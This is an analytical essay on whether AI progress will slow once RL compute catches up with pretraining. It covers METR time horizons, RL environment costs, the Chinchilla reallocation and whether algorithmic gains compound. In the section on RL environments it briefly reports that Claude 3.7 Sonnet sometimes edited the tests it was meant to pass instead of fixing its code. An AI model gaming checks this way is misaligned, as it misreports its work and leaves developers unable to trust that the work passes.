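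Developers would do better to divide new compute among pretraining, inference and RL. If gains are logarithmic, the best division gives each use a share proportional to its coefficient in the formula, here ½ for pretraining, ⅓ for inference and ⅙ for RL. Ord suggested the same ratio in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (Tremlett and Ord, 2026). RL would then receive a third as much compute as pretraining, so a developer that gives the two equal compute has already passed the ideal ratio, unless pretraining has become less useful than these estimates assume.

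In October 2025 Ord wrote that pretraining scaling had stalled and that, with RL near its limit, developers "may have lost the ability to effectively turn more compute into more intelligence". In the paper version a month later, he changed "may have lost" to "may be losing" and allowed for one or two more jumps in reasoning ability beyond GPT-5. On this view, developers would have to rely mainly on longer answers for further gains, which cost more with every user and question.

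Some forum readers thought this undervalued RL. One expected the next thousandfold increase in RL compute to help at least as much as the last, because models would learn to make good use of still longer answers and could then do longer, more valuable tasks that customers would pay more for. Ord agreed that further RL would have this effect, but doubted that customers' willingness to pay would grow as fast as the number of tokens. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* makes the related objection that if a longer task takes more tokens but costs the same fraction of what a human would charge, the extra tokens reflect more work.

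Developers can also use long answers as training data. They can let a model think at length, keep its best work, and train the next model of similar size to produce work of that quality with less thinking. Some of the gains from inference would then become training gains, and the cost per answer could fall again. Ruiloba Portilla finds that the preconditions are in place, since generating good reasoning has become much cheaper, but could not tell from public data whether companies were doing this. If they are, Ord's split between training and inference describes the first reasoning models and applies less well to later ones.

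### Has pretraining stalled?

The dispute over pretraining matters most. When all three kinds of compute grow fourfold, they produce 0.6 steps of progress a year, and without pretraining's contribution that would fall to 0.3.

Ord's main evidence that pretraining now brings poor returns is GPT-4.5, which OpenAI trained with about ten times GPT-4's compute, released with little fanfare and soon withdrew. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum accepted that RL gains are mostly inference gains and would prove a one-time boost, but disputed the evidence from GPT-4.5. The commenter argued that the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 took 100 times more compute, so nobody should have expected a tenfold increase to look as impressive. The commenter expected the compute for another hundredfold increase to arrive only in 2028 to 2030, and saw pretraining as paused until then, not finished.

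In reply, Ord separated three claims that the word "stalled" had run together.

- Scaling laws describe how a model's error in predicting the next token falls as compute grows. Ord thinks these may still hold, perhaps without any bend in the curve.
- Pretraining compute for leading models used to grow more than tenfold a year, and he puts the current rate at less than threefold.
- Each tenfold increase also brings less practical benefit than before, possibly because developers have already used nearly all the books and are now adding text such as Reddit comments.

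In another exchange he illustrated the difference between scaling laws and practical value with the example of a model trained on Wikipedia and an unlimited supply of nursery rhymes. Its prediction error would keep falling as it trained on more rhymes, but it would not become more useful.

Ord supported the claim about growth with Epoch AI's estimate that OpenAI's leading model had used only about twice as much training compute as the original GPT-4, nearly three years later. He also pointed out that xAI had scaled up the most without producing the best model. Another commenter countered that GPT-4.5 scored ten times as high as GPT-4 on SWE-bench, which looks like a normal return on a tenfold increase in training compute. Ord accepted that the evidence was subjective and disputable, but thought the reaction to GPT-4.5, inside and outside OpenAI, had been much weaker than to GPT-4.

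The two sides largely agree about what happened in 2025 but disagree about why. Large models were expensive to run on the chips available then. Ord counts that as part of the reason pretraining stalled, while his critic sees a delay that new hardware will end. Nesov estimates that the largest practical models grew tenfold in 2026. If he is right, that supports the critic on timing, but it does not show whether each tenfold increase still improves models as much as before. Ord described the slump as at least temporary and possibly permanent, and estimated that pretraining was contributing about half as much to AI progress as before GPT-4. A forecast that assumes pretraining contributes nothing therefore goes further than he does.

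### When progress should slow

In February 2026, Ord said in the thread that he expected "appreciable slowing in 2027+ rather than 2026". He thought RL compute could grow about tenfold before it matched pretraining compute, and that developers could then afford another tenfold increase, because OpenAI had already paid for a training run ten times larger with GPT-4.5. He added that new data centres were about to come online and that researchers could still improve the methods.

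He gave no precise rate for the slowdown. He expected the boost that growing compute had given AI progress since 2020 to become roughly half as strong, but made clear that he did not mean progress itself would halve on a fixed date. He also allowed that a new way of using compute might take over from the old ones, as successive chip technologies had kept Moore's law going. His forecast is therefore considerably milder than the closing lines of his October essay, and fast progress in 2026 does not contradict it.

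Even after 2026, a slowdown might take time to appear in METR's time horizon. Ord noted that METR's results could keep rising partly because developers spend more on inference, and a test that ignores cost would miss much of the problem he describes. He expected the slowdown to be larger outside the benchmarks, since RL mainly improves skills that a program can check and that AI companies care enough about to train.

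## The case that the faster trend will last

Josh You and Toby Ord each calculated that one use of compute will become too expensive to keep growing quickly. Someone can accept most of their calculations and still expect the faster trend to last if they think RL compute is one source of progress among many and developers will find others in time to replace it.

### Trends made of successive advances

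In *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, argued that the straight lines on AI charts come from many hard-won advances. The people working on each advance think it is big enough to break the trend, but together the advances only produce the trend, and progress would have slowed without them. The end of one advance is therefore no reason to expect the line to bend, since it stayed straight when earlier advances ran out.

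A simple model makes the logic exact. Suppose a new advance arrives every T years and each one eventually adds A points to a capability index. Over a long period the index rises by

A / T points a year

however quickly each advance pays off. With six-point advances arriving once a year, the index gains 6 points a year. A single advance worth 12 points would be only a level shift. For a slope change to 12 points a year, advances would have to be twice as large on average, or come twice as often.

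The argument is therefore evidence against a collapse after parity, but it does not show that forecasts should extrapolate the fast rate of 2024 and 2025, and Greenblatt did not claim that they should. He thought RL and reasoning models had probably caused somewhat above-trend progress in 2025, but not a massive break from the trend. He counted perhaps two such breaks in about 20 years: large-scale deep learning, beginning with the image-recognition network AlexNet, and possibly generative pretraining, beginning with GPT-1. At a rate of one every ten years, the chance of at least one in any three-year period is about a quarter. He also allowed that advances could "randomly peter out", or that the trend could be the early part of a curve that later flattens.

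Most of Greenblatt's post argued against people who expected progress to speed up further. They thought companies had so far trained on poor RL environments, and that good ones would bring a jump. Greenblatt replied that better environments had already driven a substantial part of the gains since late 2024, so further improvements to them were part of the existing trend. Putting more effort into environments also leaves less for other work that was probably almost as useful. He also responded to the suggestion that companies had been botching their largest training runs and would soon stop, arguing that even a fourfold gain in effective compute is worth only about half a year of progress.

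Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) puts the doubling time of METR's time horizon at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. It says the 2025 figure might reflect a one-time bump when o3 came out, with progress since then close to the historical rate. It makes a moderate forecast of about 170 days for the next two years, which would bring two-week tasks within reach around the start of 2028. Starting from GPT-5's time horizon, a doubling time of 135 days would bring that date forward by six months, and 210 days would delay it by about seven months.

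### The slowdown some forecasters expected in 2026

Greenblatt went into 2026 expecting progress to be a bit slower than in 2025. According to a footnote in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), he thought that RL had offered easy gains in 2025 and that some of the progress had come from letting AIs spend more relative to what a human would cost. These are mild versions of the catch-up reading and of Ord's argument. By the spring, he expected progress in 2026 to be a good deal faster than in 2025.

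New models had beaten his expectations twice in a row, first Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, then Claude Opus 4.6. He now put the doubling time for all of 2025 at about 3.5 months, down from the 4.4 months he had calculated in August. If o3 had been a one-time jump, slower progress later in the year should have raised the average towards seven months. METR's change of task set explains part of the drop, but the later results contradict the idea that the fast period ended with o3.

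*I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes another forecaster's similar experience. The forecaster made the prediction when Claude Opus 4.5 held the record at about five hours. The 2019–2025 trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026, but the forecaster raised the median to 24 hours to allow for a faster recent pace and put the 20th percentile at around 15 hours. Claude Mythos Preview had reached at least 16 hours by the middle of the year.

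These misses count against assuming that progress slows as soon as a plausible reason for slowing appears. They are weaker evidence on whether RL can keep producing gains. Greenblatt still thought his two reasons held to a moderate extent, but expected them to be outweighed by a large increase in training compute (probably mostly for pretraining), better software for coordinating AIs on big tasks, and the help AIs were giving to AI research. Progress should look like this if one advance takes over from another, but also if Nesov is right that a jump in model size hid the end of the RL catch-up. We could distinguish the two explanations only if a year passed in which no new advance took over.

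The faster trend may also apply to a narrower range of tasks than the headline figures suggest. Greenblatt estimated that the 50% time horizon was about 20 times longer on software tasks that are cheap and easy to check than on METR's tasks, because an AI can write its own tests and keep working until they pass. He found that judgement in less clear-cut cases was improving substantially more slowly. He suspected that this judgement depends mainly on pretraining or on RL in the particular field, and he guessed that pretraining progress was two to three times slower than overall progress.

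### What has to keep growing

The combined trend from successive advances stays straight only while developers keep increasing the effort they put into finding them. Greenblatt makes a similar point, writing that there are always further ideas worth pursuing because effort has grown exponentially. In the model above, if effort stopped growing while ideas got harder to find, T would lengthen and the trend line would bend.

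Experience in AI research suggests that this condition matters. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin (2026) relays a researcher's remark that some work that took a year of a doctorate a decade ago would now take an afternoon, partly because of shared code libraries. Yet progress stayed roughly constant over that decade. Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, adds that Anthropic's research staff has grown from tens to thousands without radically speeding up its progress. If so, AI research has needed large increases in effort just to maintain its pace.

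In Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025), Greenblatt guessed that training compute would grow 3.5-fold a year and that better algorithms would multiply its effect by another 4.5 each year. Effective compute, the raw compute a developer would have needed to get the same result without newer algorithms, would then grow about 16-fold a year. More than half of that growth, measured in orders of magnitude, would come from algorithms. At 16-fold a year, the fourfold gain from fixing botched runs equals half a year of progress, because 4 is the square root of 16.

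Parity does not directly change either factor. Total compute can grow 3.5-fold a year whether RL takes 1% of it or half, but algorithmic progress could slow from the assumed factor of 4.5 a year. Epoch AI had estimated that algorithms cut the compute needed for a given pretraining error by a factor of about three a year. Greenblatt raised this to 4.5, largely because RL had improved models in ways that pretraining error does not capture. If RL's contribution disappeared and algorithmic progress fell back to a factor of three, effective compute would grow 10.5-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale that is only 15% slower, and a four-month doubling time would lengthen to about 4.7 months.

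That would be a strong argument for a lasting faster trend if the numbers fitted the recent past better. Raising the factor from 3 to 4.5 speeds up the growth of effective compute by about 17%, but the doubling times Greenblatt quoted imply that progress in 2025 was roughly 50% faster than the historical rate. Either RL brought much larger algorithmic gains than he assumed, in which case more could disappear after parity, or the time horizon depends on something that effective compute leaves out. He called the 4.5 a best guess and said he was open to substantially higher estimates.

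In the same post he wrote that progress might slow qualitatively once RL compute caught up, but he left open whether the slowdown would be substantial. He also expected growth in total compute to slow by around 2029, because investors would reach their limits or chip factories would run out of capacity, and progress to slow perhaps two or three years later. So even on a favourable view, the trend lasts only into the early 2030s unless another input speeds up.

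### Better environments as the next source of gains

Compute may not have been the scarcest input to RL. Greenblatt believed in May 2025 that companies were short of useful environments rather than chips, and he guessed that they could already afford about 30 times more RL compute than o3 had used. If environments are the limit, better ones could keep raising capabilities after RL compute reaches parity.

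Models learn much more from some RL environments than from others. SemiAnalysis describes one RL stage for Alibaba's Qwen-3 that used fewer than 4,000 questions. It took extensive filtering and many trial runs to find questions that covered many subfields and were new to the model and very challenging, but still within its ability. A faulty grader also wastes compute, because the model learns to exploit it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes edited the tests it was supposed to pass instead of fixing its code. A developer who repairs such a flaw gets more learning from the same compute.

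Greenblatt estimated how much AI companies could spend on training environments. OpenAI spent perhaps $30 billion in total in 2025 and Anthropic perhaps $6 billion, so a company at the upper end could spend more than $1 billion on environments by giving them a twentieth of its budget. $1 billion would buy 10 million environments at $100 each, the price of about an hour of a decent software engineer's time, or 100,000 at $10,000 each. He compared these prices with the cost of the compute needed to train on each environment. A long attempt at a hard programming task might cost $0.10 to $1, and a model might make 100 to 1,000 attempts, so each environment would use $10 to $1,000 of compute.

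| Price per environment | Number that $1 billion buys | Compute to train on all of them once |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | 10 million | $100 million to $10 billion |
| $1,000 | 1 million | $10 million to $1 billion |
| $10,000 | 100,000 | $1 million to $100 million |

Greenblatt thought it reasonable to spend as much on building an environment as on training with it, to within a factor of ten. At the lowest prices in the table, a company would struggle to afford the compute to train on all the environments it had bought. At the highest prices, it would run out of environments long before it had spent a frontier-sized compute budget. Whether compute or environments are the limit therefore depends on how much quality matters, and Greenblatt did not know exactly how returns to quality behave.

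The market for RL environments suggests that the expensive ones are scarce. Kourabi and Patel counted more than 35 companies selling environments by January 2026. A working copy of a website, where a model can practise ordering food or filling in forms, often cost about $20,000, and OpenAI had bought hundreds. Even 500 copies would cost only $10 million, a small fraction of Greenblatt's $1 billion, and developers can reuse them for later models. Something besides money evidently limited the number. Kourabi and Patel also believe that buyers were acquiring defunct start-ups just to get private code they could turn into programming tasks.

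Automated pipelines can make programming tasks more cheaply, but most candidate tasks fail the checks. One pipeline began with 450,000 proposed code changes from 30,000 public repositories. A language model wrote the installation instructions for each project, and a program kept only the tasks whose tests confirmed that the human fix worked. That left 21,336 tasks, just under 5%. DeepSeek used 24,667 tasks from GitHub to train its V3.2 model. At Greenblatt's compute costs, training on that many would take between $250,000 and $25 million. A company spending hundreds of millions of dollars on RL for software would need many more tasks, or much longer ones. Some pipelines make more tasks by having a model plant bugs in working code, although these bugs are less realistic than those from real projects.

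On this evidence, environments probably limited RL on realistic tasks in 2025, which makes parity a weaker reason to expect a slowdown. But spending on environments can also go through a one-time catch-up. Going from $10 million to $1 billion is a hundredfold increase, and another hundredfold increase would bring spending to $100 billion. Once environments take up a stable share of the budget, spending on them can grow only as fast as the budget does.

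To get round that limit, developers would have to make environments cheaper or better for the same money. Greenblatt thought such improvements might matter more than higher spending, though he expected them to carry over to later models less well than other algorithmic progress. AI systems could also build the environments themselves. In 2025 he guessed that models would need to manage 24-hour tasks at 80% reliability before they could do this mostly alone. He thought that might take three years, with their contribution growing gradually until then. In 2026 he was still unsure whether AIs' strength on easily checked tasks would help much, since an environment's quality is hard to judge.

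Outside software, each graded attempt can also cost far more. Kourabi and Patel note that a developer can run and grade 64 attempts at a coding task for very little money, while one biology experiment can cost hundreds or thousands of dollars and take hours. Environments could sustain fast progress in programming for years without doing the same for laboratory science.

### What the developers say

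In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025), Dario Amodei wrote that RL was a powerful new paradigm early on its scaling curve, and that the field was at a "crossover point" where it could therefore make big gains quickly. Supporters of the durable-trend reading can cite this as a developer's view that much more progress was to come. But the catch-up reading relies on the same explanation for the fast gains. On Amodei's figures, a company spending $1 million on RL would reach $1 billion after only three tenfold increases.

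Elsewhere in the essay, Amodei gave reasons to expect lasting progress. He wrote that companies regularly find ways to make training more efficient, most of them small but a few worth a factor of ten. He guessed that together they cut the cost of a given capability about fourfold a year. He also wrote that developers occasionally add a new kind of scaling. This is close to Greenblatt's view, in which RL is the latest of several advances.

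Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) says that the length of task AI can complete has been doubling about every four months, down from every seven. Claude Opus 3 could complete tasks of about four minutes in March 2024, Claude 3.7 Sonnet about an hour and a half a year later, and Claude Opus 4.6 about 12 hours a year after that. If the trend holds, AI could in 2026 complete tasks that take a skilled person days, and in 2027 tasks that take weeks.

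The four-month figure is based on METR's measurements, so it does not depend on Anthropic's word, and METR's own recent estimate is 131 days. But the extrapolation is too imprecise to favour the faster trend. The next table starts from 12 hours in March 2026 and applies both doubling times.

| Doubling time | End of 2026 | End of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 57 hours, or 7 working days | 457 hours, or 11 working weeks |
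| 7 months | 29 hours, or nearly 4 working days | 96 hours, or more than 2 working weeks |

Both rows give days in 2026 and weeks in 2027, so Anthropic's forecast could come true even if progress immediately fell back to the old rate. Anthropic's three examples imply a doubling time of 2.7 months in the first year and 4 months in the second. Three models from one company are too few to establish a slowdown, but they don't show a steady rate either.

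Anthropic considers the trend unlikely to stall because every capability it can measure has followed the same curve, and none has bent. But all the readings predict that the curve would not bend before parity. Anthropic also lists things that could stop progress, including shortages of chips and electricity and the possibility that more compute and data cannot produce research judgement. Its extrapolation does not identify which input would keep the doubling time at four months if RL scaling slowed, so it is of little use for forecasting the rate after parity.

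Both statements come from Anthropic, which has a stake in the answer because it sells AI models and needs investors to pay for larger ones. Amodei was arguing for controls on chip exports to China, a policy that matters more if extra compute is about to bring large gains. In an essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Ord cited Amodei as an example of how AI companies advertised the gains from reasoning while playing down the end of rapid pretraining growth. In 2026 Anthropic was also arguing for international arrangements that would allow a slowdown, and fast progress strengthens that argument too. The company had earlier told the US government that it expected AI to match Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines by late 2026 or early 2027, a forecast Greenblatt disputed in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*. These are reasons to give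 the measurements more weight than the predictions, but they don't make the measured trend wrong.

AI-assisted research is the main candidate for a source of progress that the older trend lacked. Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, and that its typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though it says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Reviewing that code has become a bottleneck. If half of all research work became eight times faster and the rest did not change, research overall would be only about 1.8 times faster (1 / (0.5 + 0.5/8)). Wiblin thinks access to chips for experiments would hold researchers back even more. AI assistance also makes the trend harder to interpret, because it could keep progress fast after parity even if RL scaling had stopped producing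 gains. So far, the capability data show little sign of a speedup from AI assistance. On Anthropic's internal version of the ECI, Mythos Preview delivered about six months' worth of progress in three months. Over the next two months, while staff were using Mythos heavily in their own research, progress returned to its earlier rate. Wiblin attributes the jump to the model's size, but cautions that he is comparing just two releases, two months apart.

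## Earlier compute reallocations as precedents: Chinchilla and others

On the catch-up reading, RL was an input that developers had underfunded and then funded properly. The field had already made one such correction. In 2022 researchers found that developers were building models too large for the amount of text they trained them on, and that spending less compute on size and more on text gave better models for the same money. This case is much better documented than RL because the researchers published their experiments and fitted a formula to them.

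### Model size against training text

The compute for a pretraining run depends mainly on the number of parameters, N, and the number of training tokens, D:

C ≈ 6 · N · D

Training a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token to make the prediction and another four to compute the weight update. A developer with a fixed compute budget can therefore train a larger model on less text or a smaller model on more.

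In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) concluded that most extra compute should go into making models larger. In their experiments, the best parameter count N grew with compute C as C^0.73, and the number of training tokens D grew as C^0.27. With ten times the compute, a developer would train a model about five times as large on about twice as much text. The large models that followed fit this advice. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, and both were trained on about 300 billion tokens. Megatron-Turing NLG had 530 billion parameters and was trained on slightly less text than either.

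Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, studied the question again with more than 400 models of 70 million to 16 billion parameters. In one set of runs they fixed the compute budget and varied the model size, and error was lowest at an intermediate size. The best model size and the best amount of training text both grew roughly as the square root of compute, so a budget ten times larger should go to a model about three times as large, trained on about three times as much text. By their estimate, a 280-billion-parameter model like Gopher would be the optimal size only with 17 times Gopher's compute budget.

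Kaplan and colleagues had reached a different answer partly because their models were mostly small, with at most 1.5 billion parameters, and partly because they trained every model on the same schedule, which made shorter runs perform worse than they could have. The early evidence on returns to RL compute also comes from a few runs at modest scale, so the best split of compute it implies could be wrong in the same way.

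### Gopher and Chinchilla

To check their result at full scale, Hoffmann and colleagues trained a model called Chinchilla, which had a quarter of Gopher's parameters, on nearly five times as much text. They treated the two models' compute budgets as equal, though Chinchilla used about 17% more by the formula above.

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
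| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Compute, by 6ND | 5.0 × 10²³ FLOP | 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP |
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 60.0% | 67.6% |
| BIG-bench (62 varied tasks) | 54.4% | 65.1% |
| RACE-h (reading comprehension) | 71.6% | 82.3% |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 79.2% | 80.8% |

Chinchilla did better than Gopher in 51 of the 57 MMLU subjects and worse in four. It used a different optimiser, the procedure that updates the parameters, and a slightly different tokeniser, so the reallocation may not account for the whole improvement. Hoffmann and colleagues had only these two large-scale runs.

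Chinchilla scored 7.6 points higher than Gopher on MMLU, which equals about 14 months of progress at the rate forecasters had expected. In 2021, 73 forecasters on average expected the best score to be 57.1% in June 2022 and 63.4% in June 2023, a gain of 6.3 points in a year. Gopher passed the first figure ahead of schedule without any reallocation of compute, and Chinchilla passed the second more than a year early.

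### Why the gain came only once

Hoffmann and colleagues described a model's prediction error, L, as a sum of three parts:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the error that no model can avoid, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term comes from the model's limited size and the third from its limited training data. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) found in *Chinchilla Scaling* that the original fit was faulty because the fitting program had stopped too early. They reconstructed the data and estimated E = 1.82, A = 482, α = 0.348, B = 2,085 and β = 0.366. Applied to the two models, the corrected formula shows that Gopher had too little training data for its size.

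| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Error from limited size | 0.050 | 0.081 |
| Error from limited data | 0.132 | 0.075 |
| Total avoidable error | 0.182 | 0.157 |
| Reduction from doubling the size | 0.011 | 0.017 |
| Reduction from doubling the data | 0.030 | 0.017 |

Doubling either N or D doubles the compute. For Gopher, doubling the data would have helped nearly three times as much as doubling the size, so its developer could gain by moving compute from one to the other. For Chinchilla, both doublings help equally. In general, the best split is where

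α · A/N^α = β · B/D^β

and Besiroglu and colleagues put it at about 20 tokens per parameter, which is Chinchilla's ratio. A developer who has reached that point can't gain anything by moving compute around. Only a larger budget, or a better method, reduces the error further. By the corrected formula, each doubling of a well-divided budget cuts the avoidable error by about 12%.

The same formula implies that a model with Chinchilla's proportions could have matched Gopher using about half the compute. This is at the lower end of the two- to fourfold saving that *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) gives for the scale of leading models. If training compute grows fourfold a year, the reallocation was equivalent to six to twelve months of growth.

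However, the correction both raised the trend line once and stopped it from flattening. Under the 2020 rule, the error from limited data shrinks by only 20% for every tenfold increase in compute, compared with about 34% at the best split. Since this was already the larger part of Gopher's error, developers who kept to the old rule would have seen their returns get worse as they scaled. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. The two rules are about equally efficient at the small scales that Kaplan and colleagues tested, but the newer rule's advantage grows with scale and reaches 3.7 times at the compute of a typical notable model in 2023.

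### How far the parallel with RL goes

Developers neglected RL before 2024 much as they had neglected training data before 2022. A simple case shows how quickly the gain from correcting such neglect runs out. Suppose capability rises equally with the logarithm of pretraining compute and the logarithm of RL compute, and RL gets a share s of the training budget. The best share is then one half, and moving to it is worth as much as multiplying the whole budget by

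g = 1 / (2 · √(s · (1 − s)))

| RL's share of training compute | Gain still available from rebalancing |
|---|---|
| 1% | 5.0 times the budget |
| 10% | 1.7 times |
| 25% | 1.15 times |
| 50% | none |

By the time RL takes a tenth of the budget, two thirds of the available gain from rebalancing (on a logarithmic scale) has been realized, and by a quarter almost all of it has. On Ord's estimates the best share for RL is lower, so the gain is smaller and ends sooner. On this reasoning, the slowdown should begin before RL and pretraining use equal compute, because the gain runs out once their marginal returns are equal.

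The comparison with Chinchilla has limits. Model size and training data both reduce the same error, which Hoffmann and colleagues could measure precisely. RL rewards a model for completing a task, which may teach it things it would never learn from predicting any amount of text. Nobody has published a formula that puts the returns to pretraining and RL on one scale, as the Chinchilla formula does for size and data, so nobody can say where their marginal returns are equal.

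DeepMind corrected a four- to fivefold shortage of training data in a single model, but developers needed several models to raise RL compute. A correction in RL compute would therefore look like a faster trend while it lasted.

Chinchilla outperformed Gopher at a quarter of the size, so it was also cheaper to run. Reasoning models got much of their gain by writing longer answers, which made them more expensive to run.

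Finally, the best split between model size and training text depends on how much the model will be used. Chinchilla's ratio gives the lowest error for a given training budget, but leaves out the cost of running the model afterwards. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes models that developers train far past 20 tokens per parameter to get a small model that is cheap to run. By the corrected formula, a model half Chinchilla's size would reach the same error with 2.6 times as much text. It would take 30% more compute to train but about half as much to generate each token, which is a good trade for a model with many users.

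The best split between pretraining and RL could shift in the same way, for example if better environments raised the return to RL. But by the table above, if RL's best share moved from a quarter to a half, rebalancing would be equivalent to only 15% more compute. The shift would have to be much larger to prolong the catch-up significantly.

### Other gains of the same kind

Researchers compare such improvements by their compute-equivalent gain. If an improvement lets a model trained with compute C reach a score that would otherwise require compute C′, the gain is C′/C. This puts very different improvements on one scale, but the result depends heavily on the choice of test.

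Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, estimated how much extra training compute would match the gains from techniques that developers add after pretraining. They used results from other papers and ran no new experiments. Most of the techniques were worth more than five times the training compute, and some more than 20 times, while the extra training typically cost less than 1% as much as the original run. For example, Toolformer, a 6.7-billion-parameter model that had learned to use a calculator and a search engine, beat GPT-3 on tests of factual knowledge and mathematics with about a twentieth of the compute. Training OpenAI's InstructGPT on human examples and preferences improved its ability to follow instructions as much as using more than 3,900 times the training compute would have, but brought no gain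 on many other language benchmarks.

A gain on one benchmark can be misleading. The last figure, a factor of 3,900, equals six years of compute scaling at fourfold growth a year, but InstructGPT was not six years ahead of its rivals in general. Even so, these cases show that developers were making large gains after pretraining, with little extra compute, well before o1.

The ninefold figure that Epoch AI gave for o1's reasoning training is a gain of this kind. Epoch AI fitted an S-shaped curve relating pretraining compute to benchmark scores for OpenAI's models. It used the curve to find how much compute would match a reasoning model's score, then divided that by the compute of the base model. Across three mathematics and science benchmarks, the central estimate was a gain of about ten times, with individual results between one and 100. Epoch AI thought this was plausibly larger than the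 gain from the transformer, the neural-network design behind modern language models, and broader than the gains from most earlier post-training techniques. Only about a tenth of the benchmarks it collected showed no improvement from reasoning, though benchmarks tend to use easily checked questions, which suit reasoning models best. The estimate includes the effect of longer answers, and it may be too low because the curve leaves out other algorithmic improvements made over the same years.

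The table converts these estimates into time, assuming that training compute grows fourfold a year.

| Change | Compute-equivalent gain | Months of compute growth |
|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla's reallocation (Ho and colleagues) | 2 to 4 | 6 to 12 |
| The transformer (Ho and colleagues) | about 7 (3 to 46) | 17 |
| Chain-of-thought prompting, many benchmarks (Davidson and colleagues) | more than 9 | more than 19 |
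| Reasoning training and longer answers (Epoch AI) | about 10 (1 to 100) | 20 |
| Toolformer, three kinds of test (Davidson and colleagues) | more than 20 | more than 26 |

The rows are not equally reliable, and figures from narrower tests are a weaker measure of general capability. On this evidence, the reasoning gain was large but not unprecedented.

### What the history implies for the next few years

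These cases suggest that the gain from shifting compute to RL will end, as the earlier gains did. Nobody got a second Chinchilla gain by rebalancing model size and data again. When each use of a fixed budget has diminishing returns, reallocation stops helping once the marginal returns are equal. This should hold for RL too, whatever the best split turns out to be.

Greenblatt draws the other inference, that gains like these kept arriving and together made up the trend. Ho and colleagues provide some numerical support. Using more than 200 evaluations of language models released between 2012 and 2023, they estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months. That average already includes Chinchilla and the transformer, as does the seven-month doubling time that METR measured from 2019. A forecaster who expects progress to return to the old trend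 after parity is therefore assuming that new one-time gains will keep coming at the old rate.

To halve the compute needed for a given level of performance every eight months, developers would need a gain the size of Chinchilla's every eight to 16 months, or a tenfold gain, Epoch AI's estimate for reasoning, every 27 months. To double that pace, they would need a tenfold gain about every 13 months.

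Progress looks less regular when each change is measured separately. Gundlach and colleagues removed components from a small modern transformer one at a time and measured how much more compute it then needed. For most components, the increase was less than a factor of two. When they extrapolated to 2023 budgets, the move to the transformer from the LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time, accounted for 72% of the total gain on a logarithmic scale, and the Chinchilla rule for most of the rest. They concluded that progress is punctuated, with long periods of small refinements between rare big changes. If so, a ten-year average is a poor guide to whether the next big change will arrive in the two or three years after parity.

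However, they extrapolated a long way from scaling experiments on models with fewer than 30 million parameters. Their total of about 3,400 times is also well short of the 22,000 times that Ho and colleagues had estimated for roughly the same period, and they left out all developments in RL.

I think the history supports the first inference about RL itself and the second about progress as a whole.

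### Whether algorithmic gains compound

Forecasts that multiply yearly algorithmic gains together assume that each gain keeps its value as the next arrives. Nesov disputed this by describing a farm that grows ten times as many apples one year, ten times as many oranges the next and ten times as many pears the year after. If the farm started with equal amounts of each, its total crop is up tenfold, not a thousandfold. He argued that cheaper chips compound over many years, while most algorithmic progress applies only to what developers are doing at the time and stops being useful a few years later. He thought that some algorithmic gains do compound and that forecasters should count them separately.

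A reader accepted the point in principle but doubted it mattered much in practice. The reader wrote that most changes people call algorithmic progress still improve on the older method at larger scales, and gave the transformer, Chinchilla scaling and probably RL for reasoning as examples.

The evidence supports parts of both positions. Ho and colleagues think some innovations, such as particular tokenisers or training settings, probably become obsolete as models grow. Gundlach and colleagues found that gains overlap. Multiplying the separate effects of the changes they tested predicted a gain of 21.7 times over the LSTM, but all the changes together gave 7.9 times, so about a third of the expected gain was lost on a logarithmic scale. Big changes can instead become more valuable as models grow, as the transformer's advantage over the LSTM did.

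Davidson and colleagues found no consistent pattern. Training a model on carefully cleaned scientific text improved its scores on mathematics benchmarks as much as increasing compute more than 67-fold. When the most common of many answers was also used, the gain was equivalent to more than 2,000 times the compute. On two broader science benchmarks, adding this step raised the gain only from about 5 times the compute to more than 6 times.

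Measured efficiency gains also depend on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues considered a series of ever larger transformers that all use mixture-of-experts, a design that activates only part of the network for each token. The series appears to become 63% more efficient every year when compared with an LSTM, but it is always twice as efficient as an ordinary transformer, so by that comparison its yearly progress is zero. The apparent progress comes entirely from growing compute, since the example includes no new inventions. A forecaster who adds such a growth rate to the growth of compute would count the same scaling twice.

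The rate of progress after parity depends on whether gains persist and whether they keep growing. The reader's examples show that old gains persist. Models trained after parity will still benefit from RL, as models after 2022 still benefited from a better balance of parameters and training data. But a gain that persists without growing only keeps capability at its higher level, so further progress needs new gains. If Nesov is right about most gains, developers also have to replace some old ones just to maintain that level.

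### The pace before and after 2022

The data can't settle whether progress sped up around Chinchilla and then slowed. Ho and colleagues tested for a one-time change in the pace of algorithmic progress at the start of each year from 2016 to 2020 and found a pronounced difference only for 2017. They had too few models to detect smaller changes, and they did not test 2022. Their data also end in 2023, which leaves little time for a slowdown to show.

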